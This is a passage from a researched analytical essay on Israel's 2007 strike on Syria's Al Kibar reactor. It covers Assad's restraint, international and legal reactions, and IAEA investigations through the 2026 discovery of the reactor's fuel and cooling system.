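Israel held to its position for another decade. After Bush described the raid in his 2010 memoir, Olmert came close to confirming it, saying that he could not deny it and did not want to.

On 21 March 2018 the Israeli army announced that it had destroyed the reactor and released video of the strike. Netanyahu, by then prime minister, praised the government, the army and the Mossad for stopping Syria from going nuclear. His intelligence minister, Yisrael Katz, said that the operation sent "a clear message" that Israel would never let countries like Iran have nuclear weapons. WGBH noted that the timing fitted this message because the United States seemed likely to abandon the nuclear deal that limited Iran's programme, but Shoval and Limor wrote that it was not immediately clear why Israel had chosen that moment.

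Iran probably explains much of Israel's decision to acknowledge the strike in 2018, but it cannot explain all of it. Olmert had also wanted to send Iran a message in 2007, and this was one of his arguments for an American strike. By 2018, speaking had become less dangerous. Syria had been through seven years of civil war, and foreign reports had attributed more than 100 air strikes on its territory to Israel. The Syrian government had absorbed those strikes and was unlikely to go to war over an announcement about the one in 2007.

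### What followed from the disclosure

American officials had kept quiet about the strike because they feared that confirming it would put Syria under great pressure to retaliate. They confirmed it in April 2008, and Syria still did not retaliate. This suggests that the lack of confirmation was not the only thing holding Assad back. The strongest version of the theory, that a struck state stays calm only while everyone stays silent, therefore looks wrong.

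Weaker versions of the claim that silence prevents escalation could still be true. Silence may matter most in the first days, when armies are on alert and leaders are making decisions in a hurry. By the time the United States confirmed the reactor seven months later, a Syrian attack would have looked more like starting a war than answering one. Assad could also go on denying the reactor, because Israel still said nothing and the US government had been badly wrong about Iraq's weapons. He had by then begun indirect peace talks with Israel, which retaliation would have put at risk.

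April 2008 is also hard to treat as a test, since the Americans chose the date because they judged that the danger had passed. Syria's inaction suggests that they were right and that, if silence did help, seven months of it were enough. But it is poor evidence of what Assad would have done if they had published the photographs on 7 September 2007.

### Why Assad held back

Israeli officials credit the zone of denial with preventing escalation, and their claim is plausible because the psychologists made their prediction before the strike. Assad certainly used the opportunity to deny what had happened. Andrew Tabler, an American expert on Syria who was in Damascus at the time, told Makovsky that Syrians believed their government and found it hard to believe that Assad had built a reactor or that Israel had destroyed it. This is one observer's impression of a country where it was dangerous to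 doubt the president aloud. Secrecy inside the regime also helped. If even the army's chief of staff had not known about the reactor, many of the officers who might have pressed Assad for revenge did not know what Syria had lost.

The problem with this explanation is that Assad himself gave up much of the zone of denial. When he told the BBC that Israel had bombed a military building, Syrians and their allies heard from their own president that an enemy had attacked the country. He could evidently accept that, but he would not admit that the target was a reactor. He therefore needed a smaller zone of denial than Israel had offered him.

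Military weakness is a simpler explanation. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Syria still weighs retaliation for Israeli raid*, published about a month after the strike, officials and analysts in Damascus said that Syria was no match for Israel's forces and was preparing to answer any further strike with guerrilla tactics copied from Hezbollah. These Syrian accounts from the time are valuable, but officials who had just failed to respond to one raid had an obvious reason to talk about how they would respond to the next. Weakness also explains more of the record than the other theories do, because it applied both in 2006, when Assad stayed out of the Lebanon war, and after the American disclosure.

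Assad still had options despite being weaker. The Israeli army thought he could and would fire missiles at cities, and Hezbollah had shown the year before how much trouble a smaller force could cause. The CIA also knew the balance of forces and still expected him to fight. Weakness made restraint sensible, but neither the Israeli army nor the CIA thought it made restraint certain.

Syria's fear of exposing the treaty breach was clear from what it did at the site. The *Background Briefing* reports that by mid-September crews were removing equipment and tearing down the ruin, often at night or under tarpaulins. On 10 October they blew up what was left of the building. They then buried the debris and put up a new structure on top. According to the American video, North Korean advisers had probably helped to assess the damage.

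Assad may also have had more to hide than the Americans realised. The IAEA reported in September 2026 that Syria had been building a reactor, according to ABC News' *Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour under Assad* (2026). Al Majalla adds that inspectors had verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal at another site, most of it in fuel rods. A war or a public complaint to the Security Council could have drawn attention to both the reactor and the uranium.

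Fear of exposure explains why Assad lied about the target better than it explains why he did not retaliate. He could have fired at an Israeli air base in revenge for his "military building" without mentioning a reactor. The American disclosure of the reactor in April 2008 should also have removed much of this motive, though he still had the fuel to protect. Israel's planners counted on the breach to make Assad want deniability, and did not treat it as a separate reason for restraint.

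The remaining explanation is that Assad wanted to talk to Israel. In February 2007 Olmert had asked Recep Tayyip Erdogan, then Turkey's prime minister, to find out whether Assad would open secret peace talks, and in April Erdogan reported that he would. On 23 October, seven weeks after the raid, Olmert met Erdogan in London, explained the attack and asked him to try again. Assad agreed. Indirect talks opened in Ankara in February 2008, but Syria and Turkey broke them off that December over Israel's war in Gaza. Israeli officials say the two sides never discussed the strike.

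Gulf News' *Bashar speaks out over Israeli attacks* found a hint of this motive in the BBC interview, where Assad said Syria was not about to attack Israel and seemed anxious not to spoil the chance of talks. But in the same interview he said the raid showed Israel's "visceral antipathy towards peace". He also threatened to stay away from an American-sponsored peace conference unless it dealt with the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured from Syria in 1967. The talks are a plausible reason for his calm in April 2008, when they were under way, but a weaker one for his calm in the first week of September 2007, when he had only an unanswered offer and had just learned what Israel had been planning in the meantime.

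Most likely, Assad did not want a war he expected to lose, and Israel's silence and his own secrecy made it easier for him to avoid one. Any estimate of how much the silence contributed is a guess, because a leader that cautious might not have retaliated even if Israel had boasted about the strike.

### Evidence that could settle it

Most of the evidence for these explanations comes from Israelis and Americans, who inferred Assad's reasons from his actions. His fall in December 2024 made it easier to interview Syrians. Al Majalla has used Syrian testimony to reconstruct how the nuclear programme worked, and people who served near Assad in September 2007 may be able to describe how he chose his response to the raid.

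Records from the days just after the strike would be the most useful, because they could show whether Assad considered retaliating. If he asked his generals for options and they told him that Syria would lose, Syria's weakness probably explains his restraint. If his aides were mainly worried about inspectors, or about the channel through Turkey, those explanations would become more likely. The best evidence for the zone-of-denial explanation would be an order that put missile units on alert, followed by another that stood them down once it was clear Israel would not claim the raid.

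Evidence from the weeks after the American briefing of 24 April 2008 matters almost as much. If the briefing led officials in Damascus to reconsider retaliating, then confirming the strike did put pressure on Assad, even though he resisted it. If nobody raised the subject, the Israelis and Americans had overestimated the effect of their silence. Messages from Iran and Hezbollah would also help, because they would show whether Assad's allies ever thought less of him for not retaliating.

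Documents from the time would be better evidence than former officials' memories. Officials of a fallen government have good reason to recall that they advised restraint, and after nineteen years they also know that restraint worked.

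## How other governments and international law treated the strike

Syria responded formally to the raid on 9 September 2007, when Bashar Ja'afari, its ambassador to the United Nations, sent identical letters to the secretary-general and the president of the Security Council. He wrote in the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 9 September 2007 from the Permanent Representative* (2007) that Israeli aircraft had come in from the direction of the Mediterranean, broken the sound barrier and dropped "some munitions" as they left, hurting nobody and damaging nothing. He called this aggression and warned of consequences "that may be difficult to control", but he asked only that the UN circulate the letter as an official document and did not request a Council meeting.

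Syria had complained very differently in October 2003, when Israeli aircraft hit what the Israeli side called a militants' training camp at Ain Al Sahib, near Damascus. Syria's envoy wrote to the UN the same day, naming the village and reporting material damage (Mekdad, 2003, *Identical letters dated 5 October 2003 from the Permanent Representative*). Lebanon's ambassador asked the Council for an emergency meeting (Kronfol, 2003, *Letter dated 5 October 2003 from the Permanent Representative of Lebanon*). In 2007 Ja'afari waited three days to complain and named no location that anyone could inspect.

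The UN Security Council held no debate on Al Kibar and passed no resolution (Chachko 2018, *The Al-Kibar Strike*). Syria's foreign minister, Walid Moallem, complained about this to the General Assembly (UN News, *Syrian Foreign Minister says Security Council should condemn Israeli acts*). But any government that wanted to raise the matter would have had to start from a Syrian letter reporting no damage. Governments friendly to Syria may also have been reluctant to raise it. *Israeli Airstrike in Syria* (Weitz 2007) relays a report that a Russian deputy foreign minister had urged Syria to go no further than a letter. The Russian foreign ministry did not comment on the report.

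### Who spoke up

By the time of Weitz's survey, no Arab government apart from Syria's had formally commented on the strike. The Egyptian weekly Al-Ahram wrote of the "synchronized silence of the Arab world". The most prominent Arab statement came from an Arab League research centre for dry-land farming, which denied the Syrian vice-president's claim that Israel had hit it but blamed Israeli media for the story.

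Moallem had shown European diplomats photographs that he said proved Israel had struck nothing, so their governments had little to protest about. When France's foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, warned of war soon after the raid, he was referring to Iran.

Weitz attributes the quiet Arab reaction to Syria's isolation, since its interference in Lebanon and ties to Iran had alienated the Sunni Arab governments. A commentary carried by CBS News suggested that the Arab states may have been quiet because Israel was. These explanations could both be true, since a government that disliked Assad could easily say nothing while neither Israel nor Syria would admit what had happened.

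Turkey was harder to ignore because it had physical evidence in the spare fuel tanks that Israeli jets had dropped, which landed on its side of the border. The Turkish foreign ministry backed Syria's protest on the day of the raid, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *TURKEY LINES UP ALONGSIDE SYRIA TO CONDEMN ISRAELI INCURSIONS*. Four days later, the foreign minister, Ali Babacan, appeared with Moallem in Ankara, where he called the incident "unacceptable" and demanded an explanation. The Israeli diplomat Alon Liel told a Turkish newspaper, "When it comes to Syria, we can remain silent ..."

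Olmert apologised to Turkey without admitting anything. The Media Line's *Olmert Apologizes to Turks “If” Israel Violated Airspace in Syria Raid* quotes him as saying that "if" Israeli planes had entered Turkish airspace, Israel had not meant to slight Turkey's sovereignty. Turkey's president, Abdullah Gul, complained to an Israeli newspaper that the apology was late but said, in an interview reported by JTA, that "the matter is closed". A third country that had proof could therefore get an apology it accepted while Israel still did not acknowledge the strike. Turkey had reason to accept the apology because it valued its ties with Israel and was being asked to carry messages between Olmert and Assad.

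North Korea protested loudly, though it had no obvious reason to care about the strike. On 11 September its foreign ministry called the raid "a very dangerous provocation", according to Ynet's *N. Korea*. Two weeks later the ruling party's newspaper denounced Washington for siding with Israel but left out the reports of nuclear trade, according to The Korea Times' *NK Denounces US for Defending Israel Against Syria* (2007). Some observers guessed from the anger that North Koreans had died at the site. Weitz thought this might read too much into it, because North Korean state media had condemned earlier Israeli flights over Syria in which nobody died.

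Syria and North Korea both protested the strike, but they complained only about airspace and bombs. Their silence about nuclear activities reflected a fear of publicity. At a Washington panel in July 2008, described in the Arms Control Association's *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Nuclear Reactor* (2008), the journalist Robin Wright suggested that this fear had kept both countries from protesting at all.

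The other countries negotiating with North Korea over its weapons, among them China, Russia and South Korea, did not want to endanger those talks by asking about Syria. South Korea's chief negotiator asked what more there was to discuss, since the North had just promised not to pass on nuclear technology.

### The complaint from Vienna

Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, was the most senior international official to criticise the strike, and he blamed Washington as well as Israel. In October 2007 he said on CNN that governments with information about a secret nuclear programme "should come to us", as JTA's *Israel, IAEA spar* (2007) reported. When the United States handed over its evidence the following April, the IAEA (2008) deplored the delay and said that Israel's use of force had undermined "the due process of verification". The IAEA named Israel as the attacker, which the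 White House had avoided doing in its official text that week.

In June ElBaradei told the agency's Board that he regretted the use of force before inspectors had a chance "to establish the facts", according to UN News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief dispatches team to Syria* (2008). By early 2009 he was saying that Israel had "violated the rules of international law". Benhorin's *Elbaradei* also reports that he accused the Americans of "sitting on the information".

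His complaint about the evidence was strong, because the IAEA inspectors responsible for assessing it saw the photographs only after Syria had buried the ruin. An earlier tip still might not have stopped the reactor in time, since the agency could have asked to visit but could not have forced Syria to let inspectors in.

### The rule that Israel did not invoke

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other's territory or independence. Just Security's *Recent Israeli Strikes on Syria and the Prohibition on the Unilateral*, a legal commentary on raids in 2018, lists three exceptions: Security Council authorisation, the consent of the state where the force is used, and self-defence. Only self-defence could have applied to the strike on Al Kibar.

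Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" and requires states that use it to report to the Security Council immediately. In practice, states do this by letter, and researchers at Harvard Law School have catalogued more than 400 such communications from 1945 to 2018. Israel sent the Council a letter defending its 1981 attack on Iraq's reactor, and the Council unanimously condemned the attack. Israel did not report the Al Kibar strike to the Council.

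To justify the strike as self-defence, Israel would have had to explain why it could act when Syria had not attacked. Terry Gill, a professor of military law, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that most lawyers accept that a state may act before it is attacked if there is clear evidence of an attack in the reasonably near future. Israel's case falls well short of that test, since Syria was still a long way from having a bomb.

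A minority of states and scholars would allow force earlier against a nuclear threat. Gill, who rejects this view, lists its criteria as a history of hostility, an ability to attack within the foreseeable future, and a last chance to prevent that attack. The Al Kibar strike is easier to justify under this view, because the reactor's start-up set a real deadline for bombing it. Chachko associates this wider doctrine mainly with Israel and the Bush administration. Critics object that it would let any state attack another on suspicion.

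Some also defend Israeli raids by arguing that the 1967 war with Syria never legally ended, so there is no new use of force to justify. According to Just Security, a "state of war" has not been legal grounds for an attack since the UN Charter took effect. The argument would also allow Syria to bomb Israel at any time.

### Can silence change the law?

Much of the law on the use of force is custom, which develops from what states do, but only when they believe the law allows or requires it (*opinio juris*). If a government destroys a secret weapons plant and claims a right to do so, and other governments accept the claim, the law may change over time. So it matters whether other governments' silence after the September 2007 strike was a kind of consent.

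Leonard Spector, a nonproliferation expert on a July 2008 panel, found governments' muted reaction to the strike "quite striking" and suggested that they were "recalibrating" their view of such attacks after years of hearing Bush defend pre-emptive war. Daryl Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association, took the silence as tacit approval, according to Defense Daily's *Silence Signals World Approval Of Israeli Air Strike*.

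Chachko made a more careful version of the argument after Israel acknowledged the strike in 2018. She warned against treating silence as acceptance, and agreed that without an Israeli legal claim, an essential element of customary law was missing. But she suggested that governments may have been more open to a preventive strike in Syria's case than in Iraq's. Syria's reactor was secret, military and much closer to Israel, while Iraq's had been declared and built with French help.

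Kevin Jon Heller, another international lawyer, answered her in *Why Al-Kibar Does Not Contribute to Pre-Emptive Self-Defence* (Opinio Juris, 2018). He relied on the International Court of Justice's judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States over American support for the Contra rebels, in which the Court said it could not "ascribe to States legal views which they do not themselves advance". Israel had offered no legal justification for the raid, and for all anyone knew, Heller wrote, it thought the raid was illegal and went ahead anyway. He argued that other governments could not be expected to guess at Israel's legal theory and object to it.

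Heller and Chachko also disagreed over a test from the UN's International Law Commission. A state's failure to react over time may count as accepting a practice as law, provided that the state was in a position to react and "the circumstances called for some reaction". Heller thought the circumstances didn't call for a reaction when nobody had made a legal claim. Chachko replied that the bombing itself might have called for one, since the Commission's commentary refers to practices that harm the silent state's interests and does not require the acting state to argue its case first.

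Chachko is right that governments can object to an act without waiting for a legal argument, and many objected to this one. In 2012, six years before Israel admitted to the attack, the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of some 120 states, condemned it as "a flagrant violation of the UN Charter". Andrew Garwood-Gowers, who had published an article in 2011 asking whether Al Kibar was a test case for pre-emptive self-defence, pointed to the declaration in a comment on Heller's post. Both he and Heller had missed it. The movement was hardly a careful judge of the facts, since it also welcomed Syria's cooperation with the IAEA a year after the agency's Board had found Syria in non-compliance. Still, its members cannot be counted among the states whose silence might be read as consent.

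But the first condition of the Commission's test supports Heller's side more than he argued. In September 2007 most governments were in no position to react, because they did not know that a reactor had been bombed, and by the time the American photographs came out the crisis was over. When Israel finally acknowledged the strike, Syria was deep in civil war and few governments wanted to defend Assad's sovereign rights. Chachko herself adds that Islamic State had at one point controlled the area where the reactor would have stood. At each stage governments had a good reason to keep quiet that was unrelated to a right of preventive attack.

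*Quantum of Silence* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2019), the Harvard paper that accompanies the catalogue of self-defence letters, is the fullest study of the general problem and supports this caution. It concludes that "there is no quantum of silence that has clear doctrinal force". Their summary, *Silence and the Use of Force in International Law* (2019), explains that the UN does not routinely tell its members about self-defence letters, so a government may be silent because it never heard of the claim. They also found that scholars who treat silence as legally significant usually do so to support wider rights to use force. The study defines silence as a lack of response to a stated legal position or to conduct that reflects one. It is doubtful whether the silence over Al Kibar meets this definition, because nobody outside Israel's government knows what legal position the raid reflected.

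Israel also gave no legal justification when it acknowledged the strike in 2018. Netanyahu said that Israel's policy of keeping nuclear weapons from its enemies remained consistent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel Confirms Syria Reactor Strike*. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice had distinguished such statements of policy from claims about what the law permits.

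### Al Kibar as a precedent

The facts of Al Kibar make it an unusually good test case for preventive self-defence, but Israel offered no legal argument for the strike. A government that wanted to bomb a hidden weapons site could cite it as evidence that other states may tolerate such an attack, but not as proof that the law allows one.

Governments sometimes regard a military operation as unlawful but still tolerate or even support it. Hakimi and Cogan explain this in *The Two Codes on the Use of Force* (2016) by arguing that two competing visions of the legal order operate side by side, each with its own policies, procedures and advocates. Al Kibar fits this description fairly well. ElBaradei and the Non-Aligned Movement applied the Charter's general rule, while most individual governments considered which states were involved and chose not to comment.

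Gill accepts that the strike may have been excusable though not lawful, and compares it to the American naval blockade of Cuba in 1962 and NATO's bombing over Kosovo in 1999. To be excused, he argues, the attacker must have used no more force than the emergency required, and there must have been virtually no chance of a negotiated settlement. Israel has a good claim to have met the first condition, because it chose the narrower of two air attacks and hit one remote site. The second is doubtful, because Olmert rejected Bush's diplomatic plan before anyone had tried it.

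Other governments' tolerance of the strike also depended on Syria's position. Syria was breaking its safeguards agreement, had few friends, and did not want anyone to examine the site. A state that had broken no agreement, which might include one with a hidden AI project, could call for an emergency meeting of the Security Council, show it the rubble, and ask it to condemn the attack.

Some lawyers think an unacknowledged strike does less harm to the law than an open one, because it leaves no legal claim for other governments to copy. Just Security's commentary disputes this, arguing that whatever an attack's formal status, governments still learn that they can ignore the rule when nobody defends the attack and hardly anybody condemns it. That worry is reasonable, but it is difficult to show that Al Kibar had this effect, because Israel had already bombed a reactor in 1981 and unanimous condemnation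 had not deterred it.

By staying silent, Israel gave up a chance to seek a recognised right to destroy secret weapons programmes. To gain such a right, a state has to claim it, say what it hit and answer objections. Doing any of that in September 2007 would have taken away the zone of denial that Israel was trying to leave Assad.

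## What inspectors found between 2008 and 2026

American officials gave the IAEA their evidence about Al Kibar in April 2008, seven months after the strike and about six months after Syria had finished clearing and levelling the site. Arms Control Today reported that inspectors reached the site nearly ten months after the attack, a delay it attributed to how little anyone had told them.

Syria let IAEA inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008. It then refused to let them return or visit three other places that the agency suspected of serving the reactor. The inspectors also asked to see the debris, any salvaged equipment and the remains of the bombs. They were still asking more than two years later, according to the IAEA's report to its Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2010).

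Some evidence remained after the site was cleared. The building had been connected to pumps that could supply enough cooling water for a reactor. Syria had also tried to buy pumping equipment, large quantities of graphite, and barite, a heavy mineral that builders add to concrete to block radiation. Syria said all of this was for civilian, non-nuclear purposes, but its Atomic Energy Commission was the buyer of the barite, and Syria's explanation of the barite's use did not match the agency's other information. Even so, the agency acknowledged in its 2010 report that it could not rule out a non-nuclear use for the building.

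### Uranium particles and Israeli missiles

The most important evidence from the June 2008 visit was a significant number of microscopic particles of chemically processed natural uranium in the samples. The particles had the same mix of isotopes as fresh fuel for a gas-graphite reactor.

Syria said the uranium came from Israel's weapons. In a letter quoted by the IAEA (2008), it called this "the only explanation" and suggested that Israel had put uranium in its missiles "to increase the destructive power". Syria asked the agency to check what the missiles were made of.

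Some armour-piercing weapons do contain uranium, but it is normally depleted uranium, a by-product of enrichment that has less uranium-235 than these particles had. By early 2009 the IAEA had also concluded that the particles' chemical composition did not fit Syria's explanation, according to Al Majalla. In 2010 the agency judged that there was a low probability that the particles had come from the missiles or drifted in through the air. Syria never produced information about the missiles to support its claim.

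Israel could have helped settle the matter. In November 2008 the IAEA asked it for information about its munitions. According to the IAEA, Israel replied a month later only that it "rejects Syrian claims on the matter". The agency sent a more specific request in May 2009, and the IAEA (2009) reported that Israel had not answered it. Israel would not confirm the raid, so it could hardly list what was in the bombs. It kept silent to help Assad deny that he had lost anything important, but this also prevented the simplest available check of his story about the uranium.

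Inspectors had other reasons to distrust Syria's explanations. In 2008 and 2009 they found particles of undeclared uranium at Syria's only declared reactor, a small Chinese-built research reactor near Damascus. Syria first blamed laboratory reference materials or a transport container. When further samples did not support this, it said staff had made tens of grams of a uranium compound from yellowcake (uranium ore concentrate) produced at a plant in Homs. The quantities were tiny, and in 2011 the agency decided to treat the matter as a routine safeguards question.

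### The "very likely" finding

By November 2010 the IAEA was warning that some information about Al Kibar was "further deteriorating or has been lost entirely". Yukiya Amano, who had succeeded ElBaradei as director general a year earlier, had to decide whether to demand access or reach a conclusion without it.

Amano could have called for a special inspection, which safeguards agreements allow when ordinary inspections are not enough. According to Crail's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*, the agency had used this power only twice, in Romania in 1992 at that country's request, and in 1993 in North Korea, which refused and set off an international crisis. Washington urged Amano to call for one in Syria, but he never did. Olli Heinonen, who had led the Syrian investigation until August 2010, told Crail that the case would have been clearer if the agency had used all its powers. If Syria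 had refused an inspection, the Board would at least have had a clear act of defiance to judge.

Amano's staff tested the American intelligence against other sources, including unclassified French satellite radar data. The nuclear analyst Mark Hibbs, who was in Vienna for the Board's meeting, attributes the agency's caution to its experience with Iraq in *Problems Facing Syria's Referral to the UN Security Council* (2011). Before the 2003 invasion, the agency had correctly concluded that Iraq had given up on nuclear weapons, although the American government said it had intelligence to the contrary.

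On 24 May 2011 Amano reported that the destroyed building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. The wording probably understated how sure his staff were. According to Hibbs (2011), in *The IAEA and Syria*, the agency told governments that month that its safeguards experts were virtually certain, and its lawyers had added the qualifier. Two days after the report, Syria promised full cooperation. But a senior Western official told reporters that at a technical briefing on 2 June, Syria disputed the agency's case without offering any evidence of its own.

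### A referral with no effect

On 9 June 2011 the Board voted by 17 to 6 to find Syria in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. Eleven members abstained and Mongolia was absent, so fewer than half of the 35 members voted in favour. The preamble to the IAEA resolution, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), repeated Amano's assessment that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor. The formal finding omitted "very likely" and referred to Syria's "undeclared construction of a nuclear reactor".

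Russia, China, Azerbaijan, Ecuador, Pakistan and Venezuela voted against. Russia argued that Al Kibar "no longer exists and therefore poses no threat to international peace and security". A diplomat from an abstaining country made much the same argument to Crail and called the legal basis "fragile". Other abstainers cited the words "very likely" and the agency's reliance on foreign intelligence.

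Some of these objections may have been pretexts. Assad was violently suppressing protests, and the day before the Board's vote, European governments had circulated a draft Security Council resolution condemning him. NATO was bombing Libya, and one ambassador told Hibbs that the nuclear resolution was "meant to further the goal of regime change". Russia would probably have protected Assad even if the reactor had still been standing. But Israel had made protecting him easier by destroying it, because the danger it posed would have been the strongest argument for Council action.

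The secretary-general passed the Board's finding to the Security Council on 16 June (UN, 2011). Two of the states that had voted against the finding could veto any response. The Council took no action against Syria, although Assad had broken his safeguards agreement and obstructed the inquiry.

### Samples under Assad and a declaration after him

In March 2024 Grossi persuaded Assad's government to reopen the matter. Inspectors took samples at two of the three suspected sites in late June and at the third in October. Assad fell in December. In June 2025 the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, promised Grossi full transparency, and the next day inspectors took more samples at one of the sites.

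They went back because the first samples from one of the three sites had contained, according to the IAEA's September 2025 report, a large number of particles of processed natural uranium. Some were consistent with the conversion of yellowcake into uranium oxide, an early step in making reactor fuel. The new authorities said they had no information that could explain the particles. *Turning a Page on Syria's Proliferation Past* (Stricker and Sharawi, 2026) identifies the site as Marj as-Sultan, near Damascus.

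News reports have confused this chronology. ABC News and *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) place the 2024 sampling at Al Kibar. The IAEA's report places it at the three related sites and refers to a future return to Al Kibar. Some outlets also date the discovery of the reactor's cooling system and the hidden fuel to 2024, but inspectors saw both in August 2026.

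Those discoveries followed a letter of 17 July 2026 in which Syria told the IAEA about a previously undeclared site and invited it to inspect any nuclear material there. A joint statement quoted by Nuclear Engineering International says that Syria had "acted on its own initiative". But American and Israeli officials told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that Israel had been watching a storage site known as Site 99, had bombed its entrances soon after Assad fell, and had threatened to bomb it again unless the nuclear material was removed. The United States asked Israel to hold off and brought in the IAEA. Syrian officials told the Americans they had not known about the material.

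Stricker and Sharawi, writing before the agency reported its findings, were unsure whether Site 99 was the place Syria had declared. It probably was, since Axios dates the agreement on the site to within a few days of the letter. The American officials wanted credit for averting a crisis, and one of them said Israel had never been on the verge of bombing. Still, a threat of force helps to explain why the Syrian government dealt with the site that summer, when it also had a country to rebuild.

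### What inspectors found in August 2026

Grossi visited Syria on 17 and 18 August. He told reporters that inspectors had to "tear down walls" and go through narrow passages to reach the uranium, and that they found boxes scattered everywhere. The agency verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Zappei's *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (2026) reports that some 55 tonnes were finished fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste. Elsewhere, inspectors saw a large stock of graphite, which Grossi linked to the Al Kibar project, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026).

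On 19 August, inspectors visited two locations other than Al Kibar and found no nuclear material or equipment, though the results of environmental samples were still pending. Syrian crews were digging at Al Kibar, and when inspectors returned there on 29 August, they saw buried cooling infrastructure that the agency judged "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor".

Yongbyon's core holds 50 tonnes of uranium metal, so 55 tonnes of fuel would be roughly one full load for a reactor of the same size. If the rods existed in September 2007, Syria already had enough fuel to start the reactor, and Olmert's fear of an early start was well founded. But nobody has established when Syria made them.

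The agency also reported that the fuel came from a plant inside Syria. In passages quoted by ABC News, it said that the first of the three related sites was for "conversion and/or fuel fabrication activities". The second and third stored construction materials, and Syria had also intended the third for "planned reprocessing activities".

This weakens the old objection that the project made no sense without a way to extract the plutonium, but it does not prove that Syria was building a bomb. Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, told AFP that there was "no evidence of any weapons programme" in Syria and suggested that the aim may have been to make plutonium for North Korea, perhaps for sale to someone else (Zappei, 2026, *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*). American officials had rejected a similar theory in 2008, and Kelley offered AFP no direct evidence for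 his. But a reprocessing plant in Syria would be consistent with plutonium meant for either country, since separated plutonium is far easier to ship than spent fuel. Evidence of work on a warhead would make a Syrian bomb the more likely explanation, but inspectors have not reported any.

### How certain the IAEA is

Murphy (2026) wrote for Reuters on 1 September, in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, that the IAEA's report had confirmed the site was a reactor under construction. But on 9 September Reuters wrote that the same report had confirmed it was "very likely" one.

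The report is confidential, but the passages quoted by news agencies support the first version. The IAEA wrote that it was "able to establish" that Assad's government had failed to report nuclear facilities, and it listed a "nuclear reactor under construction" among them with no qualifier. The second version probably comes from the agency's statement that it had confirmed its previous assessment, which in 2011 was that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor. The EU (2026) also told the Board that the agency had confirmed its earlier assessment, and then listed a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor similar to Yongbyon's among the things Syria had not declared.

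The physical evidence also leaves little doubt that the site held a reactor. It is very hard to think of another kind of plant that would need cooling pipes, a stock of graphite and 55 tonnes of clad uranium rods, though the pipes alone might have belonged to one. Grossi called the reactor "almost completed" and said, "That was a very serious proliferation concern" (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*).

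On 9 September 2026 the Board terminated the 2011 finding of non-compliance. Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia proposed the resolution, which passed by consensus, so Russia and China did not object. Delegates applauded, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe into Syria’s Past Secret Nuclear* (2026). The resolution encouraged Syria to continue digging at Al Kibar and asked Grossi to keep the Board informed.

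In the Danish Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Nordic and Baltic States* (2026), the Nordic and Baltic governments took this as proof that the Board had been right to keep the case open for fifteen years. Their argument has some force. The 2011 finding did not move Assad while Russia protected him. It took effect only after an unrelated revolution, when it left his successors, who wanted to restore Syria's standing abroad, with a formal breach to clear up.

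### Why proof took almost two decades

Iran's delegation blamed the bombing. *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), from Iran's mission in Vienna, says that a deputy head of the IAEA had acknowledged a week earlier that past attacks had impeded the agency's access to sites in Syria. Iran's own nuclear sites have been bombed, so it has an obvious interest in this argument, and it is paraphrasing the official. Still, the bombs wrecked the structure that inspectors would have wanted to measure and left a ruin that Syria could clear away.

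Syria then did much more to hide the evidence when it demolished and buried the ruin. Zappei and Colborne (2026) report in *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* that Grossi thought it "very possible" that the Syrians had set off some explosions to hinder an investigation. Yet part of the cooling system survived the bombs and the demolition, and inspectors could see it once a Syrian government was willing to dig. The fuel and graphite had been in storage, so Syria only had to show them to inspectors. Most of the delay therefore came from Assad's refusal to let inspectors look. If he had let them excavate in 2008, they could have found much of what they found in 2026.

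Israel and the United States kept quiet to leave Assad a zone of denial, but their silence also gave him time to destroy evidence before inspectors arrived. Syria cleared the site in the first eight weeks after the strike, while both governments kept their photographs from the IAEA. If they had shared the photographs in September 2007, the agency could have asked to visit while part of the building was still standing. Assad might well have refused, but demolishing the building after an official request to inspect it would have been much harder to explain to the Board.

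### The fuel that the strike did not touch

Israel destroyed the reactor but left the fuel. Yadlin, the former head of Israeli military intelligence, said in August 2026 that the decision had focused on the main building. According to Al Majalla, Israel had reasoned that any uranium Syria held would lose its value once the reactor was gone. Israel may have had little choice, because intelligence agencies did not know where Syria made its fuel or how much it had.

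This was largely right about a Syrian bomb. Natural uranium metal cannot produce a nuclear explosion. To get weapons material from it, Syria would have needed another reactor or an enrichment plant, and there is no sign that Assad built either after 2007. The strike stopped the plutonium route, though it left 73 tonnes of uranium behind.

But the uranium could still have been valuable to somebody else. Logan Mintz of the Nuclear Threat Initiative told Liechtenstein that a covert weapons programme could process such metal into plutonium. A country with a suitable reactor might have been able to use the rods themselves, and North Korea had the reactor on which Al Kibar was modelled. For almost nineteen years, including thirteen of civil war, no inspector counted the uranium or checked that it was still there. None is known to have gone missing, but that is weak reassurance because nobody outside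 the programme knew how much there was to begin with.

Israel's later behaviour also suggests that the stock was not worthless. If Site 99 was the fuel store, Israel thought its contents dangerous enough to bomb the entrances and then threaten another attack. According to Axios, someone could use the material in a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive matter with ordinary explosives. Natural uranium would make a poor dirty bomb because it is only mildly radioactive. The more serious worry was that Israel could not be sure who would control the site after Assad.

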